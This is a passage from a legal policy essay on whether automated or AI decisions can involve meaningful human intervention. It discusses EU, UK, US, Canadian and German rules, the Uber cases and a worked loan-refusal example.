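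The regulators broadly accept this. The Dutch regulator recommends tracking how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, but only as a starting point for further investigation. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also raises doubts about whether the officers judged independently. The joint guidelines look for "actual influence on the result", which is better understood as what a bank officer would have done if the file had pointed the other way. The phrase could be read more harshly, since an officer who never changes anything may seem to have no influence, but that reading would punish a bank for having an accurate system.

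To test whether reviewers notice errors, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation slips misleading data or false outputs into their work. If the bank planted 20 obvious errors among the files and the officer caught 18, a 2% override rate on the rest would look reasonable. If the officer caught only two, the bank would struggle to show that the review was meaningful. Airport security has long used a similar method, inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of luggage to keep screeners alert.

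A high override rate does not by itself show that human intervention is meaningful. People sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, and the Dutch regulator warns that this aversion can reintroduce human bias. Reviewers may also override the algorithm less often if they know their overrides are being counted, as in Poland. The regulator says staff should not fear punishment for going against the algorithm, although the organisation must still be able to check the quality of their work.

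### The Uber and Ola rulings

Courts have had few chances to apply these elements. In the best-known cases, which drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It argued that its staff had investigated the suspicions before deciding, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

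The appeal court found that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic, and noted that Uber had said little about what they were qualified to judge. The employees also had not spoken to the drivers before deciding. Although people had taken part, their competence and the information they had were therefore both in doubt. In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to automated deductions from drivers' earnings, among other things, and ordered the company to explain how it had reached those decisions.

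The Uber ruling is useful because the dispute was about the quality of the human involvement. It also shows that a company claiming its staff made a decision must be able to prove what they did, since a driver cannot know what happened in a fraud team's office. In Version B of the loan, the bank would fall far short of this because it could produce only a record of a click.

### The 2026 fine on Uber

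In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber without an account. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

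The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The French authority, the CNIL, passed the complaint to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention". Because the regulator found that no one had reviewed the decisions, it did not have to consider whether a reviewer had enough time or training.

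Uber disputes this, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. The regulator says that a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

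If people did review every permanent deactivation, part of the regulator's finding is wrong, and a court will have to look at the records. The chance to dispute a suspension is a weaker reply. Like the bank's offer of a review in version A, it comes after the software has stopped someone's income, so it cannot show that a person took part in the decision to suspend. The figure of 126 matters mainly for the size of the penalty. It covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud.

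PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed. As of 8 October 2026 there was no final court decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine may not stand, since PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

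Even if the fine is upheld, it will not do much to clarify how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator punished a company for having none. The 2023 ruling is the better guide for an organisation whose staff do look at the screen.

### Tax checks and hiring

The Dutch regulator has also applied the standard to public bodies that use algorithms to choose whom to check. In October 2024, it accepted that these bodies may select people automatically without a specific law, so that staff can then examine those cases with meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The body must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and then reassess it periodically.

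In an August 2025 letter to the tax office, the Belastingdienst, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed the condition that being selected as a risk may have significant consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention. In its response, the Belastingdienst summarised the regulator's concerns, including that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it. Organisations should worry more about being unable to demonstrate intervention, because many of them may have conscientious staff but no record of what those staff do.

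This division of the process suits the benefits office that flags suspicious claims. Software may refer a claim to an official, but the office should not suspend payments until the official has examined it. The division also avoids a long argument about whether the flag is itself a decision, at least as long as the flag does not affect the claimant in the meantime.

The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on automated recruitment. Its main finding, quoted by Keystone Law (2026), was that many employers that automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" somewhere in the process. The law firm adds that employers do not realise this or know which safeguards they should have in place. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence of a similar problem more widely, with organisations implementing meaningful human involvement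 inconsistently.

All six elements are missing for the 380 applicants whom the ranking tool left off the recruiter's screen. Employers in the EU may soon have to answer for such exclusions, because the European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment for its 2027 enforcement action.

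## Laws that allow AI decisions and also require a human

Regulators worked out those six elements because Article 22 does not define its key words. Some legislators have since written clearer rules.

These laws seldom use the phrase "AI-generated decision". Their usual terms, such as "automated processing" and "automated decision-making system", also cover software that follows fixed rules. Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition does mention a machine's decision and a meaningful human role in the same sentence. It requires public agencies that use facial recognition "to make decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects to ensure that those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". The law defines this as review or oversight by trained people with the authority to alter the decision.

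"Subject to" could mean that a trained person reviews every decision, or only that someone can, just as court judgments are subject to appeal although most losing parties never appeal. The timing of the review is also unclear. A reviewer can alter only a decision that already exists, which suggests review afterwards, but an agency could also comply by having an officer check each match before anyone acts on it. The words "or oversight" weaken the duty, since a person can oversee a system without looking at individual cases.

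A paper from ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, groups the Washington law, the GDPR and a Canadian directive as examples of one "emerging pillar of AI regulation", the requirement that people keep authority over decisions. But the wording of these laws differs on the human's role. Some let AI decide and offer access to a human afterwards. Others reserve the decision for a human, require a human to confirm the output, or allow full automation only where the decision requires no judgment.

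### A machine decides and a human reviews on request

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect in February 2026. The old rule allowed solely automated decisions only in the same three situations as the EU's. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described the reform as a material relaxation, because it dropped those limits for most decisions. Similar limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

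A UK bank that runs version A therefore no longer has to show that it needs to automate its refusals. But under Article 22C, it must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the refusal.

The new articles distinguish between a human who helps to make a decision and one who intervenes later. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision". Under Article 22C, the applicant can obtain human intervention "in relation to such decisions", which have already been made. A reviewer who reads her file a week later and upholds the refusal has intervened in an automated decision without helping to make it. The UK wording leaves little doubt that a human can intervene in a decision after it has been made automatically.

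It is equally clear about version C, where the officer's involvement before the refusal means that the decision was never solely automated.

Article 22C gives the applicant a right to "human intervention". Computer Weekly described this as a right to "meaningful human intervention", but the word "meaningful" appears in Article 22A, not in Article 22C. Article 22C also gives the applicant a right to contest the refusal, which would be pointless if the reviewer could not change it. A bank would therefore have a weak argument that Parliament left the word out on purpose and that a quick look by someone in a call centre is enough.

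It is still uncertain how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside the rules. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the organisation relied on profiling to reach the decision, but Article 22A sets no threshold. Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could in principle use this power to have version B classified as a human decision.

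The UK's parallel rules for the police combine automated decisions with human involvement more directly. A police force that makes a solely automated decision about someone normally owes that person much the same safeguards as the bank owes its applicant. Section 50C of the Data Protection Act 2018 lifts that duty where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with "meaningful human involvement", though the person may never be told about the decision or the reconsideration.

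The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives borrowers a right to human intervention on request. Under Article 18, the right applies whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if the decision is not based "solely" on that processing. The borrower can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans up to €100,000.

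This gives the applicant in version C a second look, because the officer also used an automated score. Article 22 of the GDPR does not give the applicant one. Insisting that its officer decided does not help the bank in version B here.

The directive is less clear about what the human has to do. It defines human intervention as a set of things the borrower may demand, and requires only that the review be "by the creditor". A lender that used a second model for the review would probably lose a legal challenge, because a review without a person is hard to describe as human intervention. But the directive sets no standard for the reviewer's competence or authority, and it does not describe the intervention as "meaningful". It also does not classify the original refusal as a human or a machine decision, since the borrower has the same right either way.

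### A human must take the decision

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a person's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being".

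Unlike the GDPR, Article 10 of the directive has no exceptions for consent or contract, so a platform cannot avoid the rule through its terms of service.

If this rule had applied to Uber's dispute with the Dutch regulator, it would not have helped Uber to show that its suspensions were brief or could be contested, because the directive requires a human to decide on suspensions as well as permanent closures. Under Article 11, if an automated system supported the suspension, the driver can also ask the platform to review it and must receive a written reply within two weeks. Together, these rules should give the driver more than Article 22 offers in any version of the loan example.

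The directive requires the decision to be "taken by a human being", but that phrase has no qualifier like "meaningful" to indicate how carefully the person must decide. An employee who clicks "confirm" on 300 suspensions a day has, in a literal sense, taken 300 decisions.

Article 10 requires platforms to ensure that the staff who oversee their automated systems have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. But these conditions apply to people who oversee the systems and evaluate their effects, and a platform could assign account closures to someone else. A court would probably extend the conditions to whoever closes the accounts, because requiring a human decision would protect hardly anyone if a click were enough to comply.

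Platforms may also dispute what counts as a suspension. Suppose a driver's app requires a selfie, fails to match it to the photo on file and locks the driver out. The platform can plausibly call a ten-minute lockout a login problem, but one that lasts all Friday night costs the driver an evening's income without any human having made the decision.

The directive requires a human decision only for the most damaging measures. Platforms may still use automated decision-making systems, which the directive defines as systems that "take or support" decisions, to assign jobs or set pay, subject to its rules on transparency and oversight.

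Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a similar rule for federal agencies. If the impact is high, ECGI notes, "the final decision must be made by a human." The word "final" allows software to make earlier decisions in the same process, so the rule permits more automation than the European wording does. An earlier decision determined the outcome for the 380 job applicants below the recruiter's shortlist.

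### A human must confirm the output

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the act bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision using relevant supporting information. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a note from the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions.

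Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the new bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

The supporting information might include managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. The employer must also give the worker written notice that it primarily used AI, a description of the employee data the system used, and the name of a person who can explain the decision further. An employer in California may therefore have to tell a worker that the decision rested mainly on AI and that a human confirmed it. Under the GDPR, an employer that had a person properly examine the case would have no reason to call the decision automated.

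"Corroborate" is an odd word for a safeguard because it means finding support for a claim, so a reviewer with that task will tend to look for reasons to dismiss the worker. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for working too slowly, and the reviewer finds two old warnings for lateness in the packer's file. The warnings support dismissal in a general way, but they do not show that the packer was slow, and a broken scanner might explain the low numbers. Employment Practices Solutions instead describes the duty as one to "independently verify" the automated decision using information from outside the system. Under that duty, the reviewer would need to ask about the scanner.

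If the reviewer finds nothing that supports the recommendation, the employer may not act on it, because it would be relying on the system's output alone. In effect, the reviewer has a veto, at least on paper. The corroboration probably also has to come before the dismissal, because an employer that dismissed someone first would have relied solely on the system at that moment.

The threshold is also likely to cause trouble. An employer that relies partly, but not primarily, on AI avoids both the corroboration and notice requirements. The employer will usually judge how much it relied on AI, and a worker who never received a notice has little reason to question that judgment. A manager could call the system's report one factor among several and not mention that it was the only reason anyone looked at the packer.

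SB 947 treats the employer as the one who decides, primarily on the basis of an AI output and with support from a human reviewer. That describes the employer's legal responsibility well enough, but it doesn't establish whether the AI or the reviewer determined the outcome when a reviewer has confirmed the decision.

### Automation only where there is nothing to weigh

Germany restricts full automation by type of decision. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, covers administrative acts, which are authorities' binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits and demolition orders. An authority may fully automate such a decision if another legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The section does not bind private companies, so it would not affect the bank.

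Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. An authority may, for example, order the owner of an illegal shed to pull it down or let it stand. A margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether the conditions are met. Courts largely accept an examiner's judgement of whether an essay deserves a pass, for instance. If an authority has neither kind of freedom, only one result is legally correct. In online car registration, an owner whose documents, insurance and payment are in order is entitled to the registration, so an official who looked at the application would have nothing to add.

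Section 35a does not provide for human intervention, but related rules do. Under section 24 of the same Act, an authority that issues decisions automatically must still consider important facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss. In practice, someone will often have to read them. German tax law is more explicit. Tax offices may assess returns automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and a taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. This lets the taxpayer bring in a human before the decision is made, instead of having to wait for a wrong decision and object to it.

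Since SCHUFA, a German statute that uses section 35a to automate decisions about people must also give those people a right to human intervention, even though the human in theory has nothing to weigh.

The restriction in section 35a also rules out less than it seems to. German trade law requires an authority to ban an unreliable trader, so the authority has no discretion. It has no margin of assessment either, because although "unreliable" is vague, the courts decide for themselves whether it applies. Deciding whether someone is reliable takes more judgement than deciding whether to tolerate a shed, yet section 35a would not stop parliament from letting software ban traders.

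Ordinary software with fixed rules is usually enough for cases that have one obvious answer. Authorities are more likely to want AI for cases with messy evidence, like that of the unreliable trader. The legal test in section 35a does not reliably separate these two kinds of case.

### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Its amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 passed separately.

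Under the Commission's proposed wording, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the three situations that Article 22 already lists. The "right not to be subject" to such decisions would disappear.

A rule that allows automated decisions *only* in three situations still forbids them in all others, so removing the prohibition, to which EDRi objects, matters less on its own than it sounds. But removing an express individual right could influence how courts decide doubtful cases.

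The change to the contract exception would have more effect. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by a machine alone. It would then hardly matter that competitors of the bank in version A still have staff assess such loans. A recital adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one, but it doesn't require the company to consider using a loan officer instead.

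EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and warns that human intervention could become a formality. Automated decisions do seem likely to become the default in online lending. The proposal's wording does not itself make human intervention a formality, because applicants keep the right to it after a decision based on contract or consent. But a bank that automates every refusal may receive many more requests for review and would have an incentive to spend little on each one.

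The proposal does not define "solely", so version B would remain as uncertain as it is now.

The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the two bodies had serious concerns about the GDPR amendments. They most sharply criticised changes other than the Article 22 amendment, particularly a narrower definition of personal data. Addleshaw Goddard lists the Article 22 amendment among the proposals that the opinion welcomes in principle, several of them subject to changes.

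Parliament has not settled its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees share responsibility for the proposal and published a joint draft report in June 2026. The report largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The committees presented it on 13 July and left negotiations on amendments until after the summer (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). By October, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the EU's electronic privacy rules, some to strengthen people's protection and others to weaken it, according to *Ranking* by the privacy group noyb.

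The member states are further along, having agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies as the position's main points. EDRi's March report that the Council had dropped the restructuring of Article 22 concerned a first compromise draft. The Council presidency circulated a revised text in May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so EDRi's report is weak evidence of what governments agreed in October. The Council still has to negotiate with Parliament, and the existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a final text.

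### The rules compared

| Rule | Who decides | When the human acts | Does the wording settle whether an AI decision can involve meaningful human intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, current and proposed | The system, in three permitted situations | After the decision, on request | No. "Solely" has no definition in either wording. |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | The system | After the decision, on request | Largely. It can if the human acts afterwards, but meaningful involvement in taking the decision means it is not solely automated. |
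| UK police rule, section 50C | The system | Soon after the decision, without a request | Yes. A person must meaningfully reconsider an automated decision. |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The system or the lender's staff | After the assessment, on request | No. The borrower has the same right either way. |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A human being | When taking the decision; Article 11 adds a review on request | Partly. It rules out AI decisions on accounts but does not define how carefully the human must decide. |
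| California SB 947 | The employer, relying primarily on the system | Apparently before the dismissal or discipline | No. A human must corroborate the decision, but it may still rest mainly on AI. |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | The authority's system | Only under other rules, such as when a person reports unusual facts | No. It limits which decisions authorities may automate and leaves human intervention to other laws. |
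| Washington facial recognition law | The agency, using the system | Unclear | Partly. It requires meaningful review of such decisions, but perhaps not of every one. |

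## Whether the two ideas exclude each other

Most of these laws leave open whether one decision can be AI-generated and also involve meaningful human intervention. There is a short argument that it cannot:

1. A decision is AI-generated only if no person judged the case before the decision took effect.
2. Human intervention is meaningful only if a person judges the case and can change the outcome.
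3. So no single decision can be both AI-generated and subject to meaningful human intervention.
4. A law that requires both is therefore either contradictory or really about AI-supported human decisions.

Premise 2 summarizes what the regulators already expect, and premise 1 fits version A of the loan. Official definitions also support the argument. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) defines a decision based "solely" on automated processing as one "where there is no meaningful human intervention". Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, quote the Amsterdam District Court giving almost the same definition in the Uber and Ola cases. By that definition, a solely automated decision with meaningful human intervention sounds like a contradiction.

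Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. Suppose the bank in version A refuses the applicant on Monday and she asks for a review. On Thursday a reviewer with the power to lend reads her whole file. Nobody judged her case before the refusal took effect, so the refusal was AI-generated under premise 1. A person has since judged it and could have changed the outcome, so the intervention was meaningful under premise 2. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that a person can intervene in a decision only before it takes effect. The Amsterdam court came close to adopting this premise when it looked for human intervention "in the decision-making process". Whether a later review counts would then depend on when that process ends.

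A law can coherently require both a decision by AI and meaningful human intervention if it is read in one of four ways. The system may decide first and a person may review the decision afterwards (sequence). A person may adopt the system's output as a decision (adoption). People may intervene in the system's rules instead of in each case (level). Or the decision may belong to the organisation, whatever produced it (attribution).

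### Gates and switches

All four readings depend on how a human act relates to the outcome. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by what would happen without the human. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without it. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.

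A well-known scale of automation from 2000, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, puts a computer that acts if a human approves at level 5 and one that gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux think the human's role changes in kind between these two levels. The change is clear when the bank's officer is out sick. No refusal letters go out if they need the officer's approval, but all of them do if they are sent at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops them.

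Whether an intervention is meaningful doesn't depend on whether it is constitutive or corrective. A required sign-off is constitutive however routine it is, so the officer in version B, who clicks without reading, has a constitutive role, while the careful reviewer in version A has only a corrective one. The exclusion argument would work if meaningful intervention had to be constitutive, but a person in either role can judge a case and change its outcome.

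Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also treat the two matters separately. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, and deliberately do not require the human to be effective. They chose this definition because lawmakers often put people into automated processes without making sure that those people can do the job. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore does not imply that anyone has judged anything.

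The reviewer in version A is hard to place in Baum and Laux's scheme, which classifies corrective humans by timing. A synchronous human can act before a particular output takes effect, an asynchronous one reviews past decisions in order to change future ones, and an anticipatory one sets limits in advance. The reviewer acts too late to be synchronous, but isn't asynchronous either, because the review changes this applicant's refusal and not future decisions. The reviewer fits the scheme only if the application, the refusal and the review count as one longer process.

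Baum and Laux accept that the answer depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Crootof and colleagues make the same point with a lift. If the task is only to move the lift to a requested floor, no human has taken part since lift operators disappeared, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. Similarly, Monday's refusal involved no human when taken alone, but the process over the whole week included the reviewer.

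### Sequence: the system decides, then a person reviews

On the sequence reading, Monday's refusal and Thursday's review are two decisions. Neither is both AI-generated and judged by a person, so the conclusion in line 3 still holds. The claim in line 4 fails, because a law can let a system make one decision and require the bank to have a person make another. Someone who instead counts a single refusal that remains open to review would reject line 3 as well.

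There is a good reason to count two decisions, the system's and the reviewer's. *Iluzja kontroli* (Kaczmarczyk, 2026), a Polish article on EU law, reports the view among legal scholars that a person who intervenes under Article 22 of the GDPR must understand the grounds of the decision and decide autonomously, not merely confirm the system's result. A reviewer who does that and upholds a refusal has made a decision without changing the outcome, just as an appeal court that upholds a conviction has decided the appeal. So the refusal was the system's decision until the review on Thursday and has been the reviewer's since, provided the reviewer did more than glance at the score.

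The wording of Article 22(3) fits this reading well. It gives people a right to obtain human intervention and "to contest the decision", so the decision must already have been made. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI described the same arrangement. In the passage quoted by Lazcoz and de Hert, the system's output "becomes immediately effective, but human intervention is ensured afterwards", and the example is a refused credit card application. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts automatically but requires them to involve "appropriately qualified staff" if the user complains, as Schwemer and Koivisto explain in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025).

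Whether a human acts before or after a decision depends on which moment is used as the dividing line, and not all the sources use the same one. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the test in the White Paper is whether the human acts before the output becomes effective, whereas in the GDPR it is whether the human acts before the decision affects the person. Suppose the bank's system marks the application as refused on Monday night, an officer studies the file on Tuesday, and the letter leaves on Wednesday. The officer reviewed a result the system had already settled internally, but nothing had yet happened to the applicant, so under the GDPR the officer took part in making the decision.

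She has to live with the refusal until somebody reviews it. If she wanted the €10,000 for a particular car, the car may be gone by Thursday. She also has to ask for the review. Lazcoz and de Hert cite Reuben Binns's objection that review on request favours people with the resources to mount a challenge, and that it corrects only one kind of mistake. People wrongly refused a loan may complain, but people wrongly given one have no reason to, and some of them will end up with debts they cannot repay.

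The best objection to saying that AI can decide first and a person can intervene afterwards is that to intervene means to step in while something is still going on. A referee who watches the recording the next day has not intervened in the match. This objection has some force, but lawyers do speak of courts intervening in decisions made months earlier. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives a natural example of the same usage, in which a customer phones an insurer and asks a human "to reconsider the automated decision" that shaped her contract, so a person steps in after the decision has been made. The objection is much stronger against a law that requires an organisation to *make* its decisions with meaningful human intervention, because a review the following week would come too late to meet that requirement.

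### Adoption: a person turns the output into a decision

On the adoption reading, premise 1 is false. "AI-generated" describes where the content came from, and a person may well have judged the case before the decision took effect. Similarly, a minister who reads a speechwriter's draft, cuts a paragraph and delivers the rest has made the speech their own, even though the speechwriter wrote it.

The White Paper's wording also supports this. In another arrangement it describes, the output "does not become effective unless" a human has reviewed and validated it, as when only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. This reviewer is a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms. Lazcoz and de Hert think Article 22(1) requires such a reviewer unless one of the exceptions applies.

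But adoption reconciles the two ideas less than it seems to. It makes the *output* AI-generated and the *decision* human, which matches the claim in line 4 of the exclusion argument that such a law is really about AI-supported human decisions. A defender can reply that legislators use "AI-generated decision" loosely, and that this does no harm as long as a person does the judging. The defender may be right, but still concedes most of the exclusion argument.

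The applicant loses her special rights under Article 22 if a person really adopted the decision, because it was then never solely automated. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Humanwashing* that people could end up knowing "not much" about the many systems that fall outside the GDPR's rule because a human is involved. Lazcoz and de Hert add that no individual right entitles the applicant to be told about the person in the loop.

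That makes it easy for a bank to count an empty act as adoption. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, some scholars read a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court, also about SCHUFA's scores, as a sign that even nominal involvement would take a decision outside the rule. Maja Brkan objected that this formal reading would leave the power with the machine and give the person too little protection. Regulators have since taken Brkan's side, so anyone who adopts a machine's decision has to judge the case. But once the law requires that, whether the human involvement counts depends only on the judging, not on the adoption.

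The system may also have shaped the adopter's own judgment. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could in principle have reached the same judgment without the system, such as a judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the evidence, from people who could not, such as a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer overlay. Between the two they place an analyst whose intuitions come from long exposure to a predictive model. Similarly, a loan officer who has seen ten years of scores might read the applicant's file without looking at her score of 38 and still refuse her, because the officer learned from the system what a bad risk looks like. It would be too harsh to say that this officer hasn't judged the case, but the officer is a less useful check on the system than a newcomer with the same skills.

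### Level: people intervene in the rules

Suppose a bank's credit committee meets every month to study a sample of refusals. It notices that many applicants lost points over bills they had successfully disputed, and has the supplier remove disputed bills from the calculation. The committee may influence more refusals in an afternoon than a loan officer does in a career. On the level reading, the committee's work counts as meaningful human intervention, so the part of premise 2 that requires a person to judge the individual case is false.

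Crootof and colleagues make the best argument for it. People choose a system's design, its training data and the question it answers, and other people put its conclusions into effect, so a regulator who looks only at the person involved in the final decision will miss most of them. Lazcoz and de Hert cite a similar argument by Marco Almada, who thinks that human intervention would be useless if it were confined to the end of the process, and that people may achieve more by intervening at the design stage.

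The White Paper similarly lists "imposing operational constraints on the AI system" at the design stage as a form of human oversight, with the example of a driverless car that must stop when visibility is poor. Baum and Laux would call the credit committee's role anticipatory. Their example is emergency braking, which happens too fast for a driver to correct, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. To distinguish this role from design alone, they require that people be able to see how the system behaves in use and revise the limits they set.

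If the committee's change lifts the applicant's score from 38 to 47, she gets her loan without anyone reviewing her case. So do others in her position, including those who would never have complained and whom review on request would not have helped. But if the committee only lowers the cut-off from 45 to 40, the bank still refuses her. Under the level reading she gets no hearing, so nobody reads the letter explaining her missed payments.

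Also, if choosing the cut-off were enough human involvement, no decision would count as "solely" automated under Article 22, because somebody always chose the cut-off. Bygrave rejected that result in 2000. Requiring an active and well-informed committee avoids it, but does not reconcile the level reading with Article 22(3), which gives each person a right to obtain human intervention, because an applicant cannot obtain a committee meeting. Baum and Laux themselves say that anticipatory control acts on the process and not on any individual decision.

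Lazcoz and de Hert favour something close to this reading, since they would treat human intervention less as an individual right and more as part of an organisation's duty to govern its systems and prove that it does so. But they want that governance to make people's interventions in decisions work, not to replace them. The credit committee seems to belong in the same supporting role.

### Attribution: the decision is the organisation's anyway

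On the attribution reading, an "AI decision" is shorthand for a decision that an organisation makes using AI, and the organisation can use a person as well. For example, a credit-scoring system cannot lend money or appear in court, so it is the bank that refuses a loan, however it reaches the decision. This reading challenges the assumption behind premise 1 that a decision belongs to a different category when no person has judged the case.

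Article 22(3) offers some support because it refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller". The phrase establishes that the controller must provide the human, but it doesn't specify what that human has to do.

Attribution has one clear advantage for the people involved because it keeps responsibility with the organisation. Crootof and colleagues describe how the nearest human tends to get the blame, and borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility and so protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it. A loan officer with 72 seconds per file would be easy to blame in this way. The EDPS likewise warns that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. If the refusal is the bank's in every version, the bank gains nothing by blaming the officer.

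The applicant gets no answer to her question, because "the bank decided" is true whether or not someone opened her file. In the same sense, an employer decides whom to dismiss whether it uses an algorithm or its director carefully considers each person. A law that requires meaningful human intervention must be meant to distinguish between these cases.

Whose decision it is depends partly on what produced the outcome. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice attributed a decision to the scoring agency because the agency's score largely determined what lenders did.

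### The three loan versions under each reading

| Reading | Version A: automatic refusal, review on request | Version B: officer clicks without reading | Version C: officer reads the file and may lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion argument | AI-generated | AI-generated, because the officer judged nothing | AI-supported human decision |
| Sequence | AI-generated, followed by a human decision if a reviewer properly examines the case | AI-generated; the click is not a review | Human decision from the start |
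| Adoption | AI-generated, with no human adoption | Human if a formal act is enough; AI-generated if adoption requires judgment | AI-generated output, human decision |
| Level | AI-generated, with meaningful intervention if people actively revise the rules | Same as version A; the click adds nothing | Human decision, whatever people do to the rules |
| Attribution | The bank's decision | The bank's decision | The bank's decision |

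The disagreement is about versions A and B. In version C the two ideas don't conflict, because the decision is AI-generated only in a loose sense of the term.

Version B is the worst case for the level reading. A bank with a conscientious credit committee could let its officers confirm refusals without reviewing them and still claim meaningful human intervention in each one.

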